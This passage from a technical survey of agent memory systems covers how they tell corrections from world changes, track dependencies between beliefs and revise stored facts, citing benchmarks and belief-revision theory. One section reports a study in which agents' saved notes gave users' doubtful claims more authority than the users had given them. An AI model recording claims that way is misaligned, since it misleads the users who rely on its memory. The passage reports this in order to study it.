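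### Wikidata's two labels

Wikidata, the knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, uses ranks and end dates to separate mistakes from changes. Every statement has one of three ranks: preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors deprecate a statement that was never right, even if people once believed it, and they can attach a reason. If a statement was right but is now out of date, they leave it at normal rank, add an end date, and can give the current value preferred rank.

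For the service that moved, Wikidata editors would add an end date of 15 March to the statement that gives port 8000. They would also give the new port's statement preferred rank, because Wikidata's simplest queries return every normal-rank statement when none is preferred and would otherwise list both ports. For the misread file, editors would deprecate the port 8000 statement.

Wikidata keeps wrong statements partly because people tend to add deleted ones again when they find the same error in a source. An agent that rereads an old configuration file could reintroduce its mistake in the same way. A deprecated entry helps only if the agent checks for it before writing. Wikidata statements have no transaction time of their own, but each page's edit history shows when editors changed them.

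Wikidata relies on people to decide which label applies. Automatic memory systems seldom include a step for that decision. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists four basic operations on an agent's memory: write, read, update and delete. Deletion is for obsolete or irrelevant entries, and none of the four is specifically for entries that were never true.

### Ending the old fact's valid time

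Graphiti, the open-source temporal knowledge graph behind the memory service Zep, stores on every edge both when the fact was true and when the system recorded it. In the design that Zep's developers published in 2025, a language model compares each new edge with related older ones. If it finds a contradiction between facts whose valid times overlap, Graphiti ends the older edge's valid time where the new one's begins. The old edge stays in the graph, so the system can still answer questions about the past. This works if the service has moved to a new port. But if the agent misread the file and the new edge starts on 20 March, Graphiti will still wrongly give port 8000 for 10 March.

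*Less Context, More Accuracy* (Liuyin Wang, 2026) presents Engram, which follows the same rule but does not call a language model in clear cases. In Wang's example, a user works at Tencent and later at Moonshot AI. Engram ends the valid time of the Tencent fact when the new job begins and links the two facts. It then returns Tencent for a query about a date before the job change and Moonshot AI for a query about today.

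Suppose instead that the user never worked at Tencent, and the agent had confused the user with a brother. If Engram dates the new fact from the day the user mentions it, the same rule leaves Tencent as the user's former employer. Engram's records have a field for the date the memory retracted a fact, and a correction belongs there. But the rule for clear contradictions sets the end of valid time instead, and only ambiguous cases go to a language model.

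An ordinary accuracy score may not reveal this fault, because a question about the current value has the same answer whether the old value was outdated or had always been wrong. Engram answers 87.5% of the questions about updated knowledge correctly on LongMemEval, a test of long-term conversational memory. Wang attributes this to a policy of using the most recent value.

### MemStrata's supersession rule

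Most agent memories store facts as texts rather than edges, and retrieve the texts most similar to a question. They usually measure similarity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. For a question about the port, such a system retrieves both "the service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080", with nothing to show which is current.

One remedy is to compare each new text with the stored ones and replace any that it contradicts. Yadav used 98 labelled pairs of texts to test whether *cosine similarity*, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings, could detect such contradictions.

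| The new text | Pairs | Average similarity to the old text |
|---|---|---|
| adds detail | 22 | 0.94 |
| contradicts it | 22 | 0.81 |
| restates it | 32 | 0.80 |
| covers something new | 22 | 0.48 |

Contradictions were slightly closer to the original than restatements were. Changing 8000 to 8080 alters less of a sentence than rephrasing it does.

Yadav reports an AUROC of 0.59, which means that a randomly chosen restatement has a 59% chance of having a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing would give 50%. The paper's abstract presents the figure as a test of restatements against contradictions, but the calculation compares restatements with all the other pairs, including those that add detail, which have the highest similarity and so lower the figure. Still, the average similarities of contradictions and restatements are so close that similarity is unlikely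 to separate those two groups either. Even the best threshold classified 15 pairs as restatements when only 10 of them were. Yadav calls this an impossibility result, which is too strong for 98 synthetic pairs and one embedding model, but the finding is a good reason not to let a similarity threshold decide what to overwrite.

Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses *supersession*, which retires a stored value when a newer one arrives for the same subject and relation. A language model first turns each new statement into a triple whose subject must not contain the value that could change. For a function name, the subject might be "the function that looks up a user record", the relation "is named" and the object `get_user_by_id`. MemStrata then looks for an active fact with the same subject and relation. If that fact has a different object, MemStrata ends the old fact's valid time, links the old fact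 to its successor and stores the new one. The comparison doesn't need a similarity threshold or a language model.

Yadav tested the rule on 90 pairs of statements about software. The statements in each pair differed in only one value, and neither contained a word such as "old", "current" or "deprecated", so the order in which they arrived was the only clue to which was current. Such words can raise accuracy. When Yadav removed an "[OUTDATED]" label from an earlier test, accuracy fell by 4 points for MemStrata and by 14 points for a retrieval system with a reranker (a model that reorders the search results), which had relied on the label.

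The table gives the share of questions each system answered with the outdated value, first when the model could decline to answer and then when it had to answer.

| Kind of change | Ordinary retrieval, may decline | Ordinary retrieval, must answer | MemStrata, may decline | MemStrata, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions | 10% | 40% | 3% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 5% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
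| Software versions | 5% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 30% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary retrieval did better on software versions, probably because the model could guess that the higher number was newer. MemStrata's advantage comes from supersession. When Yadav turned it off and left the rest of the system unchanged, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as ordinary retrieval.

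The comparison favors MemStrata because the right answer is always the value that arrived last, and only MemStrata uses the order of arrival. Ordinary retrieval that showed the model each entry's date would be a stronger baseline, but it is not among the eight configurations Yadav compares. The statements also follow templates with a single changeable value. MemStrata matched 97% of the renamed functions correctly but only about 44% of facts in freer prose, where it scored 62% against 74% for retrieval with a reranker. All the answers came from one model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might handle conflicting entries differently.

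MemStrata also treats every contradiction as a change in the world. When a new value arrives, its rule ends the old fact's valid time, whatever the reason for the new value. Text that doesn't fit a triple goes to a language model whose instructions define a contradiction as "world changed / decision reversed" and include no verdict for a mistake. After the misread configuration file, MemStrata would therefore record port 8000 as valid until the correction arrived. Yadav's tests couldn't detect this because they cover only current values.

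MemStrata stores the start and end of each fact's validity, but Yadav's tests use order of arrival in place of time and leave real dates to future work. "Port 8000 until 20 March" therefore accurately records what the memory held, even if port 8000 was a mistake. In that case, the record is false only if someone reads it as a history of the service. The old log about port 9000 would cause a worse error. If the extractor gave it the same subject and relation as the current port, MemStrata would retire 8080 and answer 9000.

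### Relations that cannot change

Supersession also works only when a subject has one value for each relation. A service may listen on one port for users and another for administrators. If both are stored as "the service's port", recording the second would retire the first. A designer can prevent this by listing the relations that allow several values or by making the subjects more specific.

Some relations cannot change. If a memory contains "Alice was born in Leeds" and then receives "Alice was born in York", one of the two must be wrong, or they concern different people. Recording this as a change would imply that Alice's birthplace was Leeds until some date and York afterwards, which is impossible. *Time is Not a Label* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing memory systems for applying the same policy to lasting relations such as "born in" and changing ones such as "president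 of".

Their system, RoMem, estimates how quickly each relation changes. It learns from a dataset of dated political events, by checking whether the object of a relation was still the same at the next observation. For a relation with speed α, the chance of a change after a gap Δt is

p = 1 − e^(−αλΔt)

where λ sets the scale of time. The speed depends on the meaning of the relation's name, so RoMem can apply what it learned about "married to" to "wedded to". It keeps every fact and, when a question arrives, ranks outdated facts of fast-changing relations lower.

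This stops recent trivia from burying Alice's birthplace, but it doesn't correct a false birthplace. A lasting relation has a speed close to zero, so the false value never fades and keeps competing with the true one. A designer could also use the speed estimate to decide how to handle conflicts. When two values conflict on a relation that almost never changes, the memory could withdraw one of them as a mistake instead of ending its valid time.

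### TOKI closes the other clock

TOKI, Ziming Wang's design, treats a contradiction as competing writes to a database. Two facts contradict each other if they share a subject and a relation but have different objects and overlapping valid times. TOKI offers four operators for choosing between such facts. Wang illustrates the operators with a patient, Alice, whose record lists penicillin as her medication from March. On 15 April, somebody enters amoxicillin.

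| Operator | Which fact wins | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | the one entered later | amoxicillin |
| Evidence-weighted | the one with the higher confidence score | depends on the scores |
| Await confirmation | the one an outside party chooses | a clinician decides |
| Per-rule | the one a stored policy selects | the list of approved drugs decides |

Each operator also specifies how strictly the database must isolate simultaneous writes, because two agents could otherwise overwrite each other's changes.

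Whichever operator runs, TOKI adds an *audit row*, which records the losing fact, the sources of both facts, the operator and the time. Ordinary queries skip audit rows, but an auditor can read them. If the old fact loses, TOKI also ends that fact's transaction time and adds the winning fact. This procedure never shortens the old fact's valid time.

That is how a memory should handle a mistake. To see how the same method handles a change, suppose the conflict is resolved in favor of amoxicillin and a doctor later asks what Alice was taking on 1 April. We don't know when she started amoxicillin, so there are two cases.

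| What happened | Amoxicillin true from | TOKI's answer for 1 April | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart was wrong from the start | 1 March | amoxicillin | amoxicillin |
| Alice switched on 15 April | 15 April | no medication | penicillin |

In the second case, TOKI has withdrawn a record that was right about 1 April, and the new record doesn't cover that date. A doctor trying to explain a rash from early April would find no medication listed. The doctor could still find the penicillin by asking what the memory held on 1 April or by reading the audit row, but neither would show whether the penicillin record was a mistake. The audit row gives the operator that settled the conflict, and "last writer wins" could apply in either case.

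Under Ziming Wang's rules, a caller could fix this by first replacing the penicillin record with one whose valid time ends on 15 April. The two periods would then meet without overlapping, so TOKI would detect no contradiction and store both facts. However, the caller has to know that the medication changed, and TOKI doesn't prompt the caller for this information.

The evidence-weighted operator can also mishandle changes. Comparing confidence makes sense when both sources describe the same moment. But a pharmacist's entry from March isn't evidence about what Alice takes in April, even though it may deserve more confidence than a hurried note from April. If the March entry has the higher score, TOKI keeps penicillin as the current medication and puts the April note in the audit row.

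TOKI's other main idea is to log the decisions of any language model that judges a conflict. Such a judge may give a different verdict when asked again. If it chooses one fact with probability p, two independent calls disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a judge picks amoxicillin 90% of the time, its two answers will differ in 18% of repeated pairs. TOKI saves the first verdict before it changes the memory, together with the facts, the prompt, the model version and its settings. If the system has to rebuild its memory after a crash, it reads the saved verdict instead of running the judge again. In Wang's test, TOKI never reversed a verdict in 245 repeated pairs, while five versions without saved verdicts did so in 17% to 20% of cases on average.

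Logging a verdict makes it repeatable, but the verdict may still be wrong. Wang also had a judge grade 75 partly correct answers under strict and lenient instructions and at two randomness settings. The verdict varied for 46 of them, and for 42 of those it depended only on the instructions. When a judge has to tell mistakes from changes, the log should include its reason as well as the winner. An auditor could then find the verdicts that relied on a doubtful reading and correct the dates.

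### Telling the agent or editing its memory

All these methods assume that a correction reaches the stored record, but it often doesn't when a user simply tells the agent it was wrong.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what happens to users' doubtful claims. In each of their 1,600 tasks, a user makes a claim in one conversation, and in a new conversation the agent is asked questions whose answers the claim could influence. The agent can carry the claim over only through notes it has written. Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

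In a comparison of remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, editing the saved notes worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. When the later questions stayed in the same subject area, editing cut the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% in the Hermes-Agent framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. Most of the failures remained, but MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23% of all runs, which limits what editing its notes could achieve. The advantage may not carry over to other models.

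Tests of requests to forget suggest why a spoken retraction can fail. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that in most memory systems, such a request changes nothing in the store. Ordinary retrieval saves the request as more text beside the entry it was meant to remove. SimpleMem, another of the systems tested, condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result, so a later request doesn't change it.

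A request to forget an entry can even strengthen it. An early version of the memory agent in *Reglos* (2026) responded to "please forget that I take sertraline" by storing the drug as an emphasized memory, because its instructions led it to treat the message as something to remember. The developers added a *tombstone*, a marker showing that the user has withdrawn an entry, and instructed the model not to rely on entries marked this way. The system then handled twelve of fourteen cases correctly in a separate test.

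A user who asks an agent to forget that they take sertraline may well still take it, so the request is not a correction. If the user wants the information gone for privacy, the memory has to delete the text itself and lose part of its history. A memory that keeps every withdrawn record doesn't comply. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such memory, Kumiho, which keeps old versions and leaves deprecated ones out of normal retrieval.

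When an agent corrects a mistake, however, deleting too much does harm. An agent that wrongly believed a service used port 8000 may have entered that number in the settings of a load balancer, the program that directs traffic to the service. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examines 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value outside its own memory. The experiment tested two ways of putting the correct value into the agent's history. One was to rewrite the agent's earlier action as though it had saved the right value all along. This hurt the agent's later work because the rewritten history hid the fact that the wrong value was still in place.

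The agent should therefore withdraw "the service runs on port 8000" but keep "on 2 March the agent set the load balancer to port 8000". The second entry describes an event and remains true whichever port was right. Without it, the agent would have no reason to go back and fix the load balancer.

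## How to notice unannounced changes and find the beliefs that depend on them

Many changes reach an agent only through remarks about something else. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant, "I enjoy riding a bike to work every day". Months later, the same user asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that goes on planning bike commutes has failed to learn from it.

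Chao and colleagues call this an *implicit conflict*, in which new information makes an old belief untenable without explicitly denying it. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief about commuting. MemStrata's supersession rule misses the second type because "has a broken leg" and "commutes by bike" are different relations.

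Another of their Type II examples requires the agent to reason from an effect back to its cause. A user recorded as living in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot and says dry heat drove it indoors, which suggests that the user has moved. A memory system that only follows dependencies forward from a changed entry would handle the broken leg but miss the move, because inferring it takes a search for the best explanation, like Boutilier's.

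### What STALE found

The STALE test contains 400 implicit conflicts, which experts checked. For each conflict, Chao and colleagues hid the two conversations among unrelated ones in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, then asked three questions, for a total of 1,200. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested.

| Kind of question | Example | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
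| Asks directly about the old belief | Does the user still commute by bike? | 92% | 69% |
| Presupposes the old belief | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new situation but mentions neither | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 15.7%. Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. LightMem scored 17.8%, and the other four scored below 10%. The weak model explains part of these low scores, but GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% without any framework, so most of the frameworks added little or nothing.

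LightMem often failed even when it had retrieved the new evidence. It retrieved that evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions and those that presupposed the old belief, and for 67.8% of the open-ended ones. When it had the evidence, it still failed 56% of the direct questions, 79% of the open-ended ones and 99% of the presupposing ones.

The problem began when the news arrived and LightMem retrieved three stored entries to compare with it. These included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing changes. Both versions then stayed in memory with equal standing. A question that mentions a bike retrieves the entry about the bike first.

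### CUPMem settles the conflict when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, a prototype that files each entry in a slot for one aspect of the user's life. When something changes, a language model reviews the entries in the same slot, the entries in other slots that the change might affect, and a few more found by searching the whole memory. The model makes one of four decisions about each entry. The last column shows how these decisions apply to the cyclist.

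| Decision | Effect on the entry | After the broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | stays active | "owns a bike" |
| Stale | moves to the archive | "cycles to work every day" |
| Replace | gives way to a new value | "in good health" becomes "has a broken leg" |
| Unknown | no longer counts as current, though nothing has replaced it | "usual way to work: bike" |

When answering a question, CUPMem uses active entries, treats archived ones as history, and rejects premises that depend on an invalidated entry. None of the four decisions covers an entry that was never true.

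With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It correctly answered 78% of the presupposing questions for Type I and 75% for Type II. On open-ended questions it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the history unaided.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer one explanation for the weakness on open-ended questions. A common safeguard, checking each claim in a draft answer against memory, can miss assumptions that the draft doesn't state. For example, a list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without saying that they do. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method found the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts for direct questions and 38% of drafts for open-ended ones. Their system, StateAuditor, also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft takes each change into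 account.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study an agent that rejoins a team after a break. Their system first scans for later events that might undermine a stored entry, then has a language model judge each flagged pair of event and entry. The results below use different judges and set-ups, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Published | Answering model | Part of STALE | Best simpler method | Method built for conflicts |
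|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | all | 17.8% | CUPMem, 68.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | all | 39.5% | StateAuditor, 73.6% |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Type II | 70.3% | TRACE, 88.8% |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Type II | 26.9% | TRACE, 54.4% |

Retrieval alone, the simpler method compared with StateAuditor, still answered only 22% of the Type I presupposing questions and 13% of the Type II ones, so the models of early 2026 had not removed that weakness. The 55.2% result dates from spring 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so it does not show the current limit.

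CUPMem's results vary widely. On a subset of Type II conflicts with a Qwen model, Xiong and colleagues measured 80.6% for CUPMem and 58.9% for TRACE, though CUPMem used four times as many tokens. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on MedMemoryBench, a set of long series of health conversations, and CUPMem scored lowest, at 20.4% with GPT-5 answering. This may be because CUPMem's slots were designed for everyday life and don't suit medical records.

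Looking harder for conflicts also produces false alarms. The full version of StateAuditor rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that rewrote answers only when correcting an outdated assumption changed 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE.

### Truth maintenance: recording the reasons for beliefs

CUPMem guesses which slots a change might affect. An agent that has recorded the reasons for its beliefs can instead look up which beliefs depend on the one that changed. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) introduced a program component for this purpose, which Doyle later described as keeping track of "what information has been computed from what".

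The system stores one or more *justifications* with each derived belief. A justification lists beliefs that the agent must hold, and may also list beliefs that it must not hold. "B can be wiped" might rest on "B holds no live data" and on the absence of any note reserving B. When the agent gives up a belief, the system takes these steps:

1. Find every belief with a justification that used the lost one.
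2. Check whether each of them has another justification that still works and doesn't lead back to the belief itself.
3. Withdraw those that have none.
4. Repeat from the beliefs just withdrawn.

A new belief can trigger the same steps. For example, a note reserving B would break the justification for wiping it. The process can also restore beliefs. If "cycles to work" depends partly on "is fit to ride", the belief returns once the user's leg has healed, without the user having to repeat it. An assistant that had deleted the entry would have lost its record of the habit because of a temporary interruption.

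Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, from 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. This suits an agent that can't yet tell whether it was wrong or the world has changed, because it can see what would follow in either case without first choosing one.

These systems relied on the program that drew a conclusion to report its premises too. A language model that writes "B can be wiped" into a memory usually doesn't record the premises. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language, but in its tests human annotators supplied the dependencies.

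### Writing down the dependency while it is in view

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, record dependencies when the agent reaches a conclusion. In their example, an assistant verifies a software library before publishing it. The library uses a model, and the model is signed with a key. All three pass, and the assistant records this in memory. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. When the user later asks the assistant to publish the library, the request retrieves "the library passed verification", which was true when the assistant wrote it, but nothing about the key.

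A better model can't solve this by reading more carefully. Suppose two memories differ only in whether they record the revocation, and the request retrieves the same entries from both. The model sees identical text, so it will make the same choice in both cases, which will be wrong in one of them. To choose correctly in both, it has to verify the library again, or something outside the retrieved text has to change what it reads.

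The Tether system adds a field to each verdict that lists the exact versions it depends on. Whenever the agent reads a verdict, Tether first follows these links through the whole memory. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, Tether performs a contraction by showing the verdict as "unknown" rather than "failed".

In simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory that stored facts separately published 62% of the items whose problem lay in something they depended on. The rate was 55% when the problem was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items and needed 37% fewer checks than if it had verified everything.

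### StateGraph: recovering dependencies from a conversation

In many conversations nobody states what a conclusion rests on. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, present StateGraph, which tries to recover these dependencies from the history. In one of their cases, the memory holds a parcel's address (12 Elm Street), a courier label printed from that address, a Thursday delivery estimate based on the label's route, and an unsent email telling the recipient about Thursday. It also records that the parcel contains a gift note. The user then asks for the parcel to go to 88 Oak Avenue instead.

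1. **Match the news to an old entry.** StateGraph recognizes that both addresses fill the same role and retires Elm Street.
2. **Propose dependencies.** It looks for pairs of entries that concern the same task, pairs in which one entry was the input to a step that produced the other, and words such as "because". Similar wording may suggest a pair but never establishes a dependency.
3. **Test each pair.** A language model considers whether the second entry would still hold if the first did not and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the dependency is strict. If the first entry merely adds support, the dependency is weak. If it makes no difference, StateGraph drops the pair.
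4. **Follow the links.** StateGraph retires an entry if a strict premise has failed and no independent support remains. If only a weak premise has failed, it marks the entry uncertain and goes no further.
5. **Check before acting.** It blocks any action that relies on a retired entry and asks for a new plan.

In this case StateGraph retired the label, then the estimate, then the email, and kept the gift note.

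Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote 50 test cases in which they knew which entries a system should retire. The table gives F1 scores, which are lower when a system misses entries it should retire or retires entries it should keep.

| Steps from the change | StateGraph | CUPMem | Model reading the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 62.9 | 57.8 |
| 3 or more | 75.1 | 49.1 | 42.6 |

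StateGraph retired 5.2% of the entries it should have kept, an error called *over-invalidation*, compared with 10.6% for CUPMem. When the researchers made StateGraph mark every dependent entry it reached as stale, its rate rose to 25.0%. Removing only the test in step 3 raised it to 19.0%, and removing only the search for independent support raised it to 21.0%. Deciding where to stop is therefore harder than following the links.

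The evidence is thin because each row rests on 10 or 15 cases, all from one team and one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the team did not record how many times it ran each system. StateGraph proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies. The researchers point out that a missed link does no harm if it leads to an entry that should survive anyway, which would explain how the system still caught 89% of the entries that should have fallen. On STALE, which doesn't test long chains, StateGraph and CUPMem scored about the same, at 52.0% and 51.7%.

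Tether's writer recovered 99.8% of the dependencies when the user stated them along with the verdict. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but an agent that notes its premises as it draws a conclusion clearly has the easier task. In a specialized field, a designer can also name the kinds of link in advance. Haghifam and colleagues use links such as "treatment for" and "monitoring for", so that when a doctor stops a treatment, the system rechecks the plan for monitoring it, even if the two notes share few words.

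### A correction reaches further back than a change

Neither Tether nor StateGraph distinguishes a premise that was always false from one that became false. This distinction matters little for conclusions about the present, but it determines which conclusions about the past the agent should still believe.

Suppose an inventory from 1 March listed live data on server A and none on server B. The agent drew four conclusions from the entry about B, and a log also supports one of them.

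```
The inventory of 1 March is accurate
├── A holds live data
└── B holds no live data
    ├── The disk removed from B on 5 March held no live data
    ├── Restarting B on 10 March interrupted nobody  <── request log
    ├── The backup of 18 March, which skipped B, was complete
    └── Wiping B on 25 March will lose no live data
```

On 20 March the agent learns that B holds live data. If a job loaded the data on 15 March, the world has changed. If B has held live data since before the inventory, the entry was a mistake.

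| Conclusion | When B had to be empty | After a change on 15 March | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed disk held no live data | 5 March | keep | withdraw |
| Restart interrupted nobody | 10 March | keep | keep, because of the log |
| Backup was complete | 18 March | withdraw | withdraw |
| Wiping B will lose nothing | 25 March | withdraw | withdraw |

The correction removes the entry's support from every conclusion the agent ever drew from it. The change does so only for conclusions about 15 March or later. One rule covers both cases. Let V(p) be the period during which the premise p was true, as far as the agent now knows, and let U(q) be the times at which the conclusion q needs p to be true. Then

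q keeps its support from p if and only if U(q) ⊆ V(p)

After the change, V(p) runs from 1 March up to 15 March, so it still covers the removed disk and the restart. After the correction, V(p) is empty. The rule also handles a late report about a short interval. If an old log shows that B held live data only from 4 to 6 March, V(p) has a gap, and the conclusion about the disk loses its support while the other three keep theirs.

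Whether a change affects a conclusion depends on the time the conclusion is about, not when the agent drew it. The agent may have scheduled the wipe on 2 March, long before the job ran, but the plan needs B to be empty on 25 March. Conversely, the agent's conclusion about the removed disk still holds after the change, even if it first thought about the disk on 19 March. Each link in the graph should therefore record the period for which the conclusion uses the premise. Tether does something similar with versions, so a library based on version 3 of a model implies nothing about version 4.

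The date of the change also matters, because it can be earlier than the date the news arrived. If the agent records that "B holds no live data" stopped being true on 20 March, when it got the news, it would keep the conclusion that the 18 March backup was complete, even though that backup missed the live data on B.

After the agent withdraws a conclusion, the news may also support a new one. Since B held live data on 18 March and the backup skipped it, the agent can conclude that the backup was incomplete. It can't conclude that the removed disk held live data, because after a correction the data may have been on another disk. The agent should leave open whether the removed disk held live data, and somebody should find that disk.

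A correction can also give the agent reason to doubt beliefs that don't depend on the mistaken one. If whoever compiled the inventory got B wrong, the agent should also check the entry for A, because it comes from the same source. A later loading job is no reason to doubt the inventory, although it may reveal something about the past, as Bob's leaving the office may.

Confusing the two operations leads to opposite errors. An agent that takes the correction for a change keeps trusting that the disk was empty, so nobody looks for the data that was on it. An agent that takes the change for a correction over-invalidates by withdrawing a sound conclusion about the disk, and sends somebody to search for data that was never there. If it withdraws everything that depends on "B holds no live data" after the change, it also drops the restart. It has then wrongly given up two of the three conclusions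 and entries worth keeping (the third is A's live data), an over-invalidation rate of 67%.

An agent that doesn't yet know whether it was wrong or the world has changed can still handle every row in which the last two columns agree. It should immediately cancel the wipe and arrange a new backup, and mark only the conclusion about the disk as disputed.

Current systems support part of this. StateGraph gives each entry a time period and checks it before following a link. It distinguishes "historical" entries, which used to be valid, from "stale" ones, which have lost their current support, but it has no status for an entry that was never true. Its 50 cases include old entries that remain correct as history, but no category in which a correction should overturn conclusions about the past. The parcel case can't show the difference either, because all its conclusions are about a future delivery.

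### Repairing the affected entries in order

Once the agent knows which entries the news has reached, it has to rewrite some of them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, give one rule for where to edit and another for what to accept. The first limits edits to

scope = Desc*(C ∪ D)

where C contains the sources that have changed, D contains the entries that failed their last check, and Desc* adds everything downstream of either. An entry outside the scope passed its last check, and nothing it rests on has changed, so it still passes. Including D keeps unfinished repairs from dropping out of sight when the next change arrives.

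The second rule, *ancestral acceptance*, is to save a new value only if it and every entry it depends on pass their checks. Suppose a service has moved from port 8000 to port 8080. The memory's port entry still says 8000, but its firewall entry already says 8080. A language model asked to make the entries consistent might change the firewall entry to 8000, which would make both entries wrong. Ancestral acceptance blocks this edit because the firewall entry depends on the port entry, which fails its check.

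Lin and colleagues replayed 130 edits that DeepSeek Flash had proposed. Accepting all of them introduced new errors in 13 cases. Checking each entry only against the saved values directly upstream still let through 5 harmful edits. Ancestral acceptance let through none and improved the memory in 67 cases. Rejecting a whole set of edits if any one failed was just as safe but improved the memory in only 48 cases. With another model, GLM Flash, whose edits did no damage under any rule, ancestral acceptance had the small drawback of holding back some correct edits.

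These checks were exact because the researchers wrote fixed rules for every entry. But most agent memories contain summaries and inferences that only a language model can redo. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build systems benefit from tracking dependencies because rebuilding gives the same result every time. A language model may summarize the same sources differently on a second attempt. *MemShift* therefore labels each derived entry with the state of its sources, the version of its definition and the writer that produced it, so that the memory system can detect a change in any of them.

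Every method here also depends on a complete graph. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a language model list the dependencies in six sets of project files. It found 414 of 426, and all twelve omissions were in one set, where it missed the same four links in each of three attempts. The missing links left two outdated entries outside the scope, so they could not be edited. Tether has the same weakness. When users stated a dependency in a different session from the verdict, the share of bad items the agent published rose from 0.3% to between 9% and 22%.

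An agent that can't rely on its graph can distrust every stored verdict as soon as anything fails. In tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, this was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. The extra checks are reasonable when each takes a few seconds and a mistake would mean publishing compromised software, but not when each requires a laboratory test or takes an engineer an afternoon.

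## Which guarantees a memory system can and cannot give

Some designers of agent memory now offer proofs as well as test scores. Kumiho, the versioned memory graph that Park presented in March 2026, comes with proofs that it satisfies most of the AGM postulates, and it passes all 49 accompanying tests. Judging such claims requires knowing which guarantees no system can combine and what each proof assumes about the language the memory uses to store beliefs.

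### Storing "if" as a belief

An agent's memory may contain rules such as "if the data isn't on server A, it's on server B". One way to interpret such rules is the *Ramsey test*, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Under this test, an agent accepts "if X, then Y" exactly when revising its beliefs to include X would lead it to believe Y. If a memory met this condition, anyone could look up in its ordinary entries what the agent would conclude from a given piece of news.

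In 1986 Peter Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test is inconsistent with preservation except in trivial cases, where the agent never has three mutually exclusive possibilities open at once. Three servers are therefore enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C holds the live data, nothing changes, and the agent has no idea which one it is.

1. The agent learns that the data isn't on C. If it then learned that the data is on B or C, preservation would make it keep "not on C". By the Ramsey test, it already accepts "if the data is on B or C, it isn't on C".
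2. Next it learns that the data is on A. This fits its beliefs, so it keeps all of them, including the conditional.
3. Now start again, but let the agent first learn that the data isn't on B. By the same reasoning it accepts "if the data is on B or C, it isn't on B", and it keeps this conditional when it learns that the data is on A.
4. Both routes lead to the same belief set. By R2 the agent adds only the news and what follows from it, and "the data is on A" already implies that the data is on neither of the other servers. This one belief set therefore contains both conditionals.
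5. Finally, somebody reports that the data is on B or C after all. By the Ramsey test, the agent must conclude that it isn't on C and that it isn't on B. By R1, it must also believe that the data is on one of them. This contradiction breaks R3.

Most theorists respond by keeping such conditionals out of the belief set. Jin and Thielscher cite the theorem as the reason to distinguish an agent's belief set from its *belief state*, which also includes whatever determines how the agent would revise its beliefs, such as a ranking of worlds. Even Bonanno, who expresses both revision and update through conditionals, keeps them out of the belief sets that the postulates apply to.

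A designer can instead drop the Ramsey test and read "if X, then Y" as "X is false or Y is true". The stored conditionals in earlier examples, such as "if A holds live data, B does not", work this way, and the theorem doesn't affect them. But they are poor guides to future revisions, because an agent that is sure X is false accepts every conditional that begins with "if X".

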